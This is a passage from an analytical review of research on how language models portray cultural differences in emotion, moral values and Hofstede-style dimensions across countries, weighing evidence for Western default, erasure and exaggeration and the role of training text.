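| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 5 |
| Positive emotions are stronger than negative ones | 6 | 6 |

All six models gave the European American persona more engaging than disengaging emotion, the reverse of the human result. Their success with the Latin American personas is therefore weak evidence that they capture cultural differences, because a model that always put engaging emotions first would have succeeded there too.

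The reversal looks less strange once positive and negative emotions are separated. Each of the four groups contains two emotions, so the averages are related as follows:

engaging − disengaging = ½ × [(positive engaging − positive disengaging) − (negative disengaging − negative engaging)]

Five of the six models correctly predicted whether European Americans felt engaging emotions (such as friendliness and shame) more than disengaging ones (such as pride and anger), for both positive and negative emotions. Their mistake was mostly in the size of the gaps, because they overstated how friendly European Americans felt relative to how proud they felt. Invented figures can illustrate the pattern in the models' results. Suppose friendliness and closeness exceed pride and self-esteem by 0.2 points, while anger and frustration exceed shame and guilt by 0.6. Averaged across positive and negative emotions,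 disengaging emotions are ahead by 0.2. If a model gets the negative gap right but puts the positive gap at 1.0, engaging emotions are ahead by 0.2 instead.

The comparison between countries is less reliable because the main test used English prompts for the American persona and Spanish prompts for the Latin American ones. In that test, every model except Qwen gave the American persona stronger engaging emotions, whereas in the human data Latin Americans expressed both kinds of emotion more strongly. When all the prompts were in English, four models correctly gave Latin Americans the larger gap between friendliness and pride, and five made them more expressive overall. Much of the apparent reversal between countries therefore came from the language of the prompt. The change of language cannot explain the mistake about European Americans, because their prompts were in English in both tests.

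Bhattacharyya and colleagues also made the models choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion, either both positive or both negative. For European Americans, five of the six models chose the engaging emotion in 54% to 69% of cases, and Gemini did so in 45%. Every model except Phi, which showed almost no difference between the groups, chose it more often for Latin Americans. Qwen, for example, chose it in 97% of cases for Latin Americans and 69% for European Americans. Most models therefore got the direction of the difference right, but they still chose engaging emotions too often for European Americans.

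The format also affected other results. When the researchers asked which persona would be more expressive, the two models that had matched people on this point in the main test, Mistral and Qwen, now mostly chose the European American.

### Why the result troubles both main views

The group the models got wrong here was the individualist one, European Americans. The models' personas were friendlier than real European Americans, which moved them towards what psychologists regard as the collectivist pattern. This contradicts critics who believe in a Western default, who usually assume that models describe Americans well and everyone else badly. It also doesn't fit the stereotyping view, because the stereotypical American is independent and assertive.

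However, that pattern may be a poor measure of collectivism. Friendliness and closeness are closer to what Talhelm and colleagues call warmth than to duty, so a friendly American persona isn't necessarily dutiful.

Researchers also disagree about whether Latin Americans are as independent as Krys and colleagues think. Salvador and colleagues see expressing warm feelings as a way of being interdependent, according to Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons*. In a second study, they found that Japanese participants expressed less positive emotion than Latin Americans or European Americans, but more guilt and shame. The result for Mexico and Chile is therefore weak evidence of how models would portray India or Japan.

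The human samples also had limits. The European Americans were all white and averaged 37 years old, while the Mexicans averaged 26 and the Chileans 24. The original study found no systematic effect of age, so age is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Warmth from post-training

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the models to favour warm, positive answers. Developers reward assistants for being friendly, and a model might carry that tone into a role it plays. This would explain why models from six developers made the same mistake, and why they inflated friendliness and closeness more than guilt and shame. In all six, positive engaging emotions exceeded negative engaging ones by a wider margin than in people.

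It might also explain the effect of language. If developers do most of their post-training in English, English prompts should produce warmer responses than Spanish ones. That fits the larger gap between friendliness and pride that the Latin American personas showed in English, but nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

Other evidence for the idea is indirect. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) found that optimism was the strongest positive emotion in eight chatbots' replies to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. But encouraging a distressed person is a different task from predicting how a Mexican student would feel.

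*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against a uniform tilt. It compared 17 models with native speakers of seven languages on what people would feel in various situations. GPT-4o chose excited, pleasant emotions 14.2 percentage points too often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose agitated, unpleasant ones, such as anger and fear, 10.6 points too often. Both models had been through post-training, so its effect on emotion seems to depend on the developer or the task, and the warmth explanation remains a reasonable guess about six particular models. A direct test would put Salvador's questions to the same model before and after post-training.

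### The writer's country and the reader's

The remaining studies cover more countries, and they raise a more basic doubt about whether models use a persona's nationality much at all.

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, separated the country of the person who describes an event from that of the person who interprets it. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries in the survey that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used for their 110-nationality study. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen2 and DeepSeek to name the main emotion in every event, answering as a person from each of the 15 countries, which produced 472,500 answers. An answer was correct if it matched the emotion the writer had reported.

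GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on the writer's country than on the reader's. It ranged from 0.62 for Chinese events to 0.80 for Austrian and Malawian ones, but only from 0.72 to 0.75 across reader personas. Giving the reader the writer's nationality hardly helped. Averaged over the 15 countries, accuracy was 0.741 when the nationalities matched and 0.739 over all readers. The exception was China, where the matching persona scored 0.67.

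Scores did not track the individualism or wealth of the writers' countries. GPT-4o scored higher on Indian (0.78) and Malawian events than on American (0.73) or Swedish ones (0.69). The models were not told where a writer came from, so these differences had to come from the text. Perhaps Chinese participants described their feelings less openly, or their reports lost more in translation, since the study used only English versions.

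The small effect of the reader's nationality is hard to judge because the study had no human readers from different countries to show how much the personas' answers should have differed. If an Indian reads a Swede's account of a quarrel, what the Swede felt is not necessarily what the Indian would feel in that situation.

The models' errors generally leaned towards sadness, which bears on the claim that models attribute shame too often. They often confused shame with guilt, and they mislabelled anger, disgust and shame as sadness. Mistral answered "sadness" so often that it identified 95% of the sad events but also mislabelled many others as sad. Turdubaeva and Lee report that Chinese personas gave more "shame" answers than other personas did.

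### An arranged marriage in six countries

Unlike that study, *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to the same questions from people in different countries. At least five native speakers in each of the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico said how they would feel in 400 situations. They chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion, and the majority answer counted as correct.

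One question was how you would feel if your parents arranged a marriage for you without your input. The majority answer was anger in the United States and the Emirates, and no particular emotion in the other four countries, including India. GPT-4 answered anger for all six, even though each prompt named the country. In six of the paper's seven printed examples, GPT-4 gave the same answer for every country, while the human answers differed between countries in all seven. The examples are too few to give a rate, but they show GPT-4 erasing cultural differences on the kind of family question where critics suspect a Western default.

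GPT-4's accuracy with English prompts that named the country was 0.64 for Mexico, 0.60 for the United States, 0.55 for the Emirates, 0.54 for Ethiopia, 0.51 for Germany and 0.40 for India. None of the 11 models scored above 0.41 for India in either English or Hindi. The models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Claude and Gemini, all older than those in use in December 2026.

This ranking also does not separate Western countries from the others. Germany's place depends on an oddity in the data, since most German respondents reported no particular emotion for 87% of the situations. A program that always gave that answer would have scored 0.87 for Germany. Every model tested scored lower because it attributed emotions to Germans in some situations where most of them reported none.

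Naming the country in English improved GPT-4's accuracy by at most six points. According to the paper's text, naming India raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 points, but the paper's tables show 0.41 without the country and 0.40 with it.

Dai and colleagues included newer models in their comparison and found a clearer advantage for English. On written scenarios, 15 of the 17 models matched native speakers best in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored 54% and 43%. However, the researchers had selected scenarios on which Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 gave different answers in different languages, so the test is deliberately hard and its scores don't indicate how often models go wrong in ordinary conversation.

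Such erasure may occur because models represent emotions similarly across languages, as *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found for Llama 3.1. But this finding does not explain the arranged-marriage answers by itself, because a model could represent anger identically in Hindi and English and still predict it for different events.

### Bodily and psychological symptoms of depression

Models can be tested on depression, which has decades of clinical research behind it. According to that research, Western patients tend to report emotional symptoms such as sadness, while patients in many Asian countries more often report bodily ones such as fatigue or pain. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients first presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. Chinese patients also reported more bodily symptoms than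 Canadians of European descent, and Japanese college women reported more bodily distress than American college women. The evidence for India concerns which symptoms psychiatrists consider important, rather than which ones people report.

The models had to pick one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14 on behalf of a depressed person. The Western personas were American, Canadian and Australian, and the Eastern ones Japanese, Chinese and Indian. Five models gave usable answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Half of the prompts told the model to consider the person's culture. For each setting, the researchers calculated:

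alignment = bodily share of symptoms for Eastern personas − bodily share for Western personas

With English prompts, the results fitted the clinical pattern in only three of 30 settings. Most differences were tiny, about 0.03 to 0.05 when the models chose several symptoms. Prompts in local languages raised alignment in half of the settings, but the improvement was statistically significant only for DeepSeek, and GPT-4o did worse throughout. This comparison changed the language only for the Eastern personas, so it cannot separate an effect of culture from a general effect of writing in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi.

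The models ranked symptoms the same way for everybody. In English, fatigue and depressed mood came first, followed by loss of interest, whatever the persona's country. A persona with no country got almost the same symptoms, and its answers were no closer to the Western personas' than to the Eastern ones', so the models erased cultural differences without defaulting to a Western pattern.

Some of the mismatch may come from the test. Its list of symptoms is taken from an American diagnostic manual and omits pain, one of the bodily complaints that the clinical research emphasises. The clinical pattern also varies with whether patients answer a questionnaire or talk to an interviewer. One common explanation is that bodily complaints are a safer way to seek help where mental illness is stigmatised. If so, patients in China may feel as sad as patients in Canada but mention it less. The prompts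 did not involve reporting symptoms to a doctor, so a model with accurate information about these differences could still have chosen the same symptoms for both countries.

### Mixed emotions in Japan and the United States

*Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five models reproduce seven differences between Japanese and American people's mixed feelings. In an earlier survey, for example, Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to combine happiness about a success with fear of troubling others, and they felt more responsible for other people's feelings. The researchers gave the models a similar survey in English and Japanese, 80 times each.

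Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-70B and GPT-4 Turbo each matched the direction of three human differences and reversed three. GPT-3.5 matched four and reversed two. Across all five models, there were 16 matches, 14 reversals and five results with no clear difference, which is about what guessing would produce. Two of the seven human differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard, so a few of the reversals may not be errors.

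When Dudy and colleagues also told the models to answer as Japanese or American participants, the language of the survey affected the answers more than the stated nationality did. ChatGPT had written the situations, and the two printed in the paper already describe the feelings as mixed, which may have limited the effect of a persona.

### Which errors the evidence supports

Lost variation has the clearest numbers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how many points of the six-point scale the answers effectively used:

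effective number of answers = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at each point of the scale. The result is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if all six answers are equally common. For European Americans, it was 4.94 among people and 2.79 on average among the models. For Mexicans it was 5.26 and 3.30, and for Chileans 5.26 and 3.23. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people.

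These answers came from repeating the same prompts, as is often the case in studies of lost variation. Raising the temperature made the answers significantly more varied only for Qwen and DeepSeek, and Qwen's answers then matched the human findings less well.

Of the errors models make about differences between countries, erasure is the best supported. The depression study found it in five models, and GPT-4's answers about arranged marriage are a striking example. Turdubaeva and Lee found that the reader's nationality had a weak effect, which is consistent with erasure, although they had no human benchmark for the size of the effect. Together, these findings suggest that models often rely on one default account of how an event feels and adjust it only slightly when the prompt names a country.

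The claim that models reverse people's emotional patterns is well supported for the balance of engaging and disengaging emotions in European Americans. All six models reversed this balance when rating emotions, and five did so when choosing between them. The evidence that models reverse the contrast between countries is much weaker, because the direction of the contrast changed with the language and format of the prompt.

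The idea that models exaggerate cultural differences in emotion has the least support. None of these studies found a model that consistently made the emotional gap between individualist and collectivist societies larger than it is in people. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found more shame in Asia-Pacific personas, but they didn't compare their regional counts with human data. But most of these tests recorded only emotion labels or ratings, so they would have missed any exaggeration in the models' explanations.

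## Whether models estimate national values correctly

In the emotion studies, models mostly attributed similar feelings to people in different countries. Surveys of values cover many more countries, so they allow a wider check of models' estimates.

### Moral concern in 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026), Zewail and colleagues compared models' estimates of six moral values with ratings from 90,802 people in 48 countries. Participants used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity (a concern with sanctity and degradation). The researchers weighted the ratings to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

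The researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate each of 36 statements. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro, as Dolan reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026). The OpenAI models gave 103,680 estimates in total. With ten repetitions, each model would give 17,280 estimates, so the total corresponds to six versions.

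The models overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia endorse the six values overall, and underestimated this for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates of care and authority tended to be too high for Western countries, while their estimates of equality and purity were too low for most countries, particularly less Western ones.

To measure the total error for a country, the researchers used the Euclidean distance across the six values:

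distance = √[sum of (model mean − human mean)²]

This distance was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. It has no sign, so it measures how inaccurate a model is, but not whether the model makes people look more or less moral. If a model put care 0.5 points too high and purity 0.5 points too low, the distance would be 0.71, but the errors would cancel out in overall moral concern. For many non-Western countries, the models' profiles were inaccurate and also underestimated overall moral concern. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, said in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) that models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany mostly right but those of Egypt and Turkey quite wrong.

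Zewail and colleagues call this moral stereotyping because people similarly overestimate good qualities in groups like their own and underestimate them in others. Models may also favour some nations in general. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), Kamruzzaman and Kim found that models given a nationality persona rated Western Europe more favourably than Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa.

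### Not the stereotype of the traditional society

Critics more often accuse models of making non-Western societies look too traditional. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) summarises the textbook contrast, in which many non-WEIRD cultures stress spiritual purity as well as duty. A model that exaggerated this contrast would overestimate how much Moroccans value purity and underestimate how much Canadians value authority.

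The GPT models erred in the opposite direction on both values. If people outside the West rate purity higher, as the textbook picture implies, these errors make the difference look smaller than it is. For example, if the true averages for purity were 4.0 in a non-Western country and 3.0 in a Western one, and a model estimated 3.3 and 2.8, both estimates would be too low and the exaggeration ratio would be 0.5.

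The word "stereotype" can mean misjudging how much a society cares about a value, or treating its members as if tradition determined what they do. Someone who underestimates how much Moroccans care about morality is making the first mistake, but not necessarily the second. A model might make both, by underrating the importance of purity in Morocco while explaining every Moroccan's decisions by religion.

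### Checks on the benchmark

Zewail and colleagues tested whether the use of English had caused the errors by surveying another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompting the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

They also tried a second framework, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models again made large errors for non-Western populations. This part of the study is the closest to the dispute about family duty, but Dolan reports the result for the framework as a whole, so it does not show that models underestimate family values in particular.

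The main survey was online, so its respondents were probably better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. That could make the models look more accurate than they are. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that religious people scored higher on purity in an earlier study of the same moral values. If online respondents in Nigeria are less religious than other Nigerians, the national average for purity is higher than the survey found, and the models underestimated it by more than the study shows.

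Response style is a more serious problem for the claim about overall moral concern, because a habit of agreeing with any statement makes a country look more moral. A model that failed to predict this habit would have misjudged how people use a rating scale, not how much they care about right and wrong. But the habit can't explain why the models' estimates were too high for care and too low for purity, since it would raise a country's scores on both.

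*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, a study of the questionnaire among trainee teachers in Ghana, found that the purity scale's reliability fell below 0.70, the usual minimum, and noted that people interpret purity in many ways. The error for purity in West Africa may therefore partly reflect differences in how people read the statements.

Models also estimate the values of Western countries better on a benchmark that does not depend on online volunteers. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey (WVS) in 55 countries and with another international survey in 39. The average correlation between models and people was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

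The best models in that study reached a correlation of about 0.90 on the WVS. If that correlation was calculated across topics as well as countries, much of it may come from easy distinctions that hold everywhere, such as people condemning bribery more than divorce. That may be why it is so much higher than the correlations Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms, which they calculated separately for each item.

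### The right direction and a 62% miss

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, show how a model can get the direction of a national difference right but its content substantially wrong. They tested JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV receives a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text.

They gave JEV the 24 questions of Hofstede's current survey as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender, and also without a persona. They did so in English and Arabic and with eight ways of phrasing the request, for 288,000 answers in all. Then they subtracted the American personas' scores from the Saudi ones and compared the result with the difference between the two countries' published scores. These are the figures for their main English version:

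| Dimension | Hofstede's Saudi–US difference | JEV's difference | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | +55 | +36.8 | −18.2 | 331 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | −7.6 | 58 |
| Masculinity (stress on achievement and competition) | −2 | +9.6 | +11.6 | 135 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (unease with ambiguity) | +34 | +15.5 | −18.5 | 342 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −43.0 | 1,849 |
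| Indulgence (freedom to enjoy life) | −16 | −43.2 | −27.2 | 740 |

The size of the miss follows in three steps:

1. Squaring Hofstede's six differences and adding them gives 8,897. The square root, 94.3, is the size of the reference difference.
2. JEV's six squared errors add up to 3,455, with a square root of 58.8.
3. Dividing 58.8 by 94.3 gives 0.62, so JEV missed by 62% of the reference difference.

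If JEV had given the same answers for Saudis and Americans, each error would equal the full reference difference, a miss of 100%. JEV therefore did better than a model with no information about the two countries, but by less than the direction of its estimated differences suggests.

To measure direction, Asseri and Asseri multiplied each of Hofstede's differences by JEV's, added the products and divided the total by 8,897. The result was 0.87, meaning that JEV covered 87% of the distance from the American to the Saudi profile. The total depends mostly on the dimensions where Hofstede's differences are large. Individualism alone contributes 4,858 of the 7,751. JEV's worst error, the reversal on long-term orientation, subtracts only 330 because Hofstede's difference there is just 10 points.

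That dimension accounts for 54% of the squared error, and without it the error would be 43%. JEV's Saudi personas attached more importance to doing a service to a friend and expressed more national pride, both of which Hofstede's index counts as short-term. These answers do resemble the stereotype of a traditional society.

JEV came close to Hofstede's published gap in individualism between Saudis and Americans, producing a gap 1.12 times as large in English and 0.82 times as large in Arabic. But Almutairi and colleagues published newer scores in 2021 that put Saudi Arabia at 48 on individualism instead of 25. Compared with the gap based on those scores, JEV's is 1.7 times as large in English and about 1.3 times as large in Arabic. Whether JEV exaggerates Saudi collectivism therefore depends on which Saudi figures are right. Asseri and Asseri treat the published scores only as a rough reference,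 since they come from different periods and kinds of respondents. The index also still counts wanting time for home life as individualist.

In Arabic, JEV covered only 62% of the distance to the Saudi profile, but its error was still 60% because it also deviated less in other directions. The direction was the same in all eight versions of the request, so unstable survey answers are unlikely to explain it.

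Adding details to the personas weakened the national difference. In English, JEV covered 96% of the distance when the persona had only a nationality and 85% when it also had an age and a gender. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* argues that if a country's name triggers a single general expectation, the name should produce one large shift and further details should add little. JEV's results fit this. Its older and younger Saudi personas also differed by 58 points on individualism, about as much as Saudis and Americans did. No human data in the study justify a gap of that size.

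### A Kenyan in English

Many users never mention their country, so their language is the only clue a model has to it. Vicario and colleagues examined how this affects a model's estimates of moral differences between countries. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions on whether acts such as divorce, cheating on taxes and political violence can be justified. They asked each question ten times in every language the surveys had used, without naming a country. They then scored each country by averaging the answers across its languages, weighting each language by the number of the country's respondents who had used it.

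Researchers compared the typical difference between each pair of countries in the surveys with the difference in the model's scores. The gap between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world was smaller in the model's scores than in the surveys. Differences between countries within each group were about the same as in the surveys or slightly larger, except between countries that share a language.

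The method itself produces part of this convergence. In Kenya, 86% of respondents answered in English and 14% in Swahili, so the model's English answers, which make up its British score, also make up 86% of its Kenyan score. Even if GPT-4o-mini had perfectly reproduced Kenyan values in Swahili, its Kenyan and British scores could differ by only 14% of the gap between its Swahili and English answers. The model's scores for Spain and Mexico are nearly identical for the same reason. The study is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned about Kenya. But it does describe a real problem for Kenyans, who will get the same answers as Britons if they write in English and say nothing about themselves.

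The convergence came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On these questions, the model's answers varied much less between countries than people's did and clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues describe the answers for other countries as more restrictive than local opinion. That is hard to reconcile with a shift towards WEIRD countries, which are more accepting on these questions. The reduced variation is therefore a safer finding than the direction of the error.

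GPT-4o-mini condemned benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax evasion and bribery almost uniformly, and more strongly than people in most countries do. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers about it varied widely from language to language.

### People who do not fit the textbook

The benchmarks so far have been questionnaire answers. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* instead compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site, with questions that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3 wrote while role-playing people from those countries.

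The researchers used word counts to check the questions against seven expectations from cross-cultural psychology, such as that Western societies are more individualist and that Asian and Latin American ones are more collectivist. They reported results for people and four of the models:

| Whose questions | Expectations met | Mixed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
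| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 6 | 1 |

People met only two of the seven expectations, so a model that met all seven would have been wrong about them. On individualism, people's questions gave mixed results, and only Llama 3-8B matched the theory. This could happen if the model had learned more about the theory than about the people, although it is one result out of 28. Llama 3-8B was also the closest to people overall.

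In the printed examples on family and relationships, someone in Argentina had asked whether they missed a person with whom they had never had a relationship. Llama's question, written as an Argentine persona, was how to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities, which comes close to restating the theory of individualism and collectivism. This is partly because the prompt included an instruction to write from the persona's "cultural context".

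The models also overemphasized family in general, ranking family and relationships among the most interesting topics across countries, whereas people asked more about the arts, beauty and business. Measures of wording varied between countries only about 37% as much for the models as for people's questions. Machine translation of the human questions and the anonymity of the site may have affected these comparisons, and people who post on the site are not a representative sample of their nation.

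### Default, erasure and exaggeration in values

The claim that models have a Western default in values can mean that they estimate Western countries' values more accurately, or that they answer as a Westerner would when given no persona. The evidence is better for the first version, which the results of Zewail and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues both indicate. The second is less clear. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that answers for a "typical person" fell among those of Catholic European countries. But JEV's answers without a persona, though closer to those of its American personas (62 points away) than to those of its Saudi ones (111 points), were still far from the American answers, given that the two groups of personas were only 100 points apart.

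The models' picture of Westerners is more accurate but still incorrect, since the GPT models overrated Westerners' moral concern. These findings do not establish whether models' advice on family dilemmas is too individualist.

Models again erase differences between countries more often than they exaggerate them. Eriksson and colleagues found that the four models' estimates of everyday norms varied only 47% to 54% as much as the survey averages, even after removing sampling noise from the averages. That noise adds variation, which could make models look worse than they are. The models were from 2026 and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Zewail and colleagues and Vicario and colleagues tested older ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that naming a country consistently moved models' answers only part of the way to that country's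 real position.

Models do exaggerate differences between countries, but only on some subjects. JEV nearly tripled the Saudi–American gap on indulgence while halving the one on uncertainty avoidance, and GPT-4o-mini exaggerated differences between countries on political violence while understating them on divorce and abortion. An average over many questions would mostly hide these opposite errors. Testing whether a model exaggerates the importance of family in India requires comparing its answers on that subject with people's answers to the same questions.

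Most of these studies compare national averages, so they can't detect whether a model understates variation within a country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* looked for this and found that the model's answers were much more concentrated than people's. A model like JEV would allow a cleaner test because it gives a probability for every option, which avoids the objection that repeating a prompt makes answers look artificially uniform. Asseri and Asseri propose comparing those probabilities with how Saudi respondents' answers are distributed in the World Values Survey or the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey.

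## What training text contributes

Language models tend to describe Western countries' values more accurately than those of other countries. The usual explanation, that they learned mostly from Western text, could mean two things. If most of the text comes from Western authors, a model may absorb their assumptions and advise everyone to put their own wishes first. If much of the English text about India or China comes from foreigners, or from textbooks that contrast those countries with the West, a model may learn how outsiders describe Indian and Chinese families instead of how those families describe themselves.

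The distinction affects how developers should fix the problem. Adding text about India would help a model that had too little information about the country. But if the added text consisted of guidebooks and management textbooks, the model's explanations could become more stereotyped.

### How much text each language has

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists the shares of 24 languages in the archive's October 2025 snapshot. The table shows ten of them.

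| Language | Share of the snapshot (%) | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8 | 1,528 |
| Russian | 6.1 | 253 |
| German | 6.0 | 134 |
| Japanese | 5.2 | 126 |
| Chinese | 5.2 | 1,184 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 558 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 335 |
| Hindi | 0.19 | 609 |
| Bengali | 0.11 | 284 |
| Swahili | 0.01 | 87 |

Relative to its number of speakers, Japanese has about 130 times as much text as Hindi. Developers also filter the archive and add other sources, which can raise the share of English much further. It was about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, according to Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*

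Many people in India and Nigeria write in English, so these shares do not show how much of the text is Western. Spelling and vocabulary offer a clue. Nayeem and Rafiei took 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, mostly different spellings or different words for the same thing, and counted how often each form appeared in six collections of training text and 21 post-training datasets. American forms were more common in all 27. In the post-training data, they made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences.

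Schools, courts and newspapers in India and Nigeria inherited British spelling, so many Indian and Nigerian authors presumably share the remaining quarter with British and Australian ones. But spelling is a weak indicator of values, since an Indian company may choose American spelling and an American may write at length about duty to parents.

### Whether more text brings a closer match

*Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (Kim and Baek, 2024) compared the answers of Llama 2, Llama 3, Yi and phi models with World Values Survey (WVS) data from 55 countries. The models generally matched Western countries best. Yi, which was trained on large amounts of English and Chinese text, matched non-Western countries better than most of the others did. Llama 3, whose training text was more than 5% non-English, matched Asian countries better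 than Llama 2 did.

Kim and Baek conclude that multilingual text improves a model's cultural range. They may be right, but the finished models they compared differed in many ways. Llama 3, for example, had trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. A closer match with Asia also doesn't remove the American lean. Haslett and colleagues found that Yi-34B and other Chinese models gave moral answers closer to Americans'.

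Other results only loosely match the amount of training text in each language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested factual knowledge about countries and found that models generally did better in Western languages than in Hindi, Japanese or Chinese. But Mixtral, trained mainly on English, German and Spanish, also did much better in Russian than in the three Asian languages. The study concludes that the mix of training text explains only part of the gap.

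### Writing about a culture and writing from within it

People rarely name their own culture when they write for others who share it. A woman in Chennai who complains online about her mother-in-law has no reason to add "in Indian culture", but guidebooks and websites for expatriates often use such phrases. A prompt containing "a person from India" therefore resembles a guidebook more than it resembles her complaint. Because a model learns to produce likely continuations of text, it may respond with the kind of description found in a guidebook.

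Much American text must describe ordinary life in the United States without calling it American. This could explain why models mention culture when they explain the behavior of Chinese or Indian people but often leave it out for Americans. The idea is plausible, but it is an inference from how training works.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, provide some of the closest evidence by tracing a model's statements to its training documents. They used OLMo-7B, whose training text, a collection called Dolma, is public. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing. The researchers then checked each food and garment in three steps:

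1. They searched Dolma for documents that named both the item and the culture. A document usually counted as evidence of a link if the two names were close enough for the model to process together and the document mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined.
2. For each culture, they calculated what share of all the documents that mentioned the item counted as evidence.
3. If one culture's share was far above the others', they classified the item as memorized for that culture.

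The model had memorized more foods for cultures that were mentioned in more documents, with a correlation of 0.67. It had memorized clothing for only 45 of the 110 cultures. Items that it gave for at least half of the cultures, such as T-shirts and chicken, made up 91% of its answers about clothing and 79% of those about food. It also attributed items from better-documented cultures to others, such as kimonos to Koreans.

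A shortage of text about a country can lead to both erasure and stereotyping. A model with little information about the country may describe its people as if they were like everyone else, or may attribute to them the best-known customs of a neighbouring country.

Li and colleagues also examined documents that mentioned the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia together. Typical words included "rights", "government" and "politics", which suggests political reporting more than accounts of everyday dress. But the researchers did not identify who wrote the documents, so some may be by Iranians and Saudis. Some of the memorized items were also not clichés, such as Western-style bridal gowns for India and business suits for Japan.

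The method would be hard to apply to explanations of behaviour, because a researcher can search for "kimono", but a story about family duty may never contain the word "duty".

### Textbooks and the outsider's voice

Language models may have learned the contrast between dutiful Asians and independent Americans from textbooks that repeat Hofstede's country scores. No one seems to have published a count of how often this contrast appears in any training collection, so its influence on models is a guess. Researchers also often evaluate language models against Hofstede's scores, as *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) notes, and later models may well train on the resulting papers.

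Web images have a similar problem. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) notes that those from African countries often reflect Western perspectives more than local ones.

Wan and colleagues reported that extra Wikipedia and Reddit text did not narrow GPT-4o's gap between countries. This is evidence against a simple lack of information. It is also consistent with outsiders' descriptions being the problem, since adding more of them should not help. But the evidence on that point is less clear, because the researchers did not test documents that local people had written for one another.

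Writing as an insider may not prevent stereotypes either. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) put 376,000 questions from Reddit communities about seven countries to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B. They suggest that a model without an insider's perspective may fall back on generalizations. But Ministral wrote as an insider most often and also generalized about groups most often. This is weak evidence because the study covers only three models, and two human annotators each rejected 29% of the "generalizing" labels they checked from the study's judge.

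### Why models so often choose Japan

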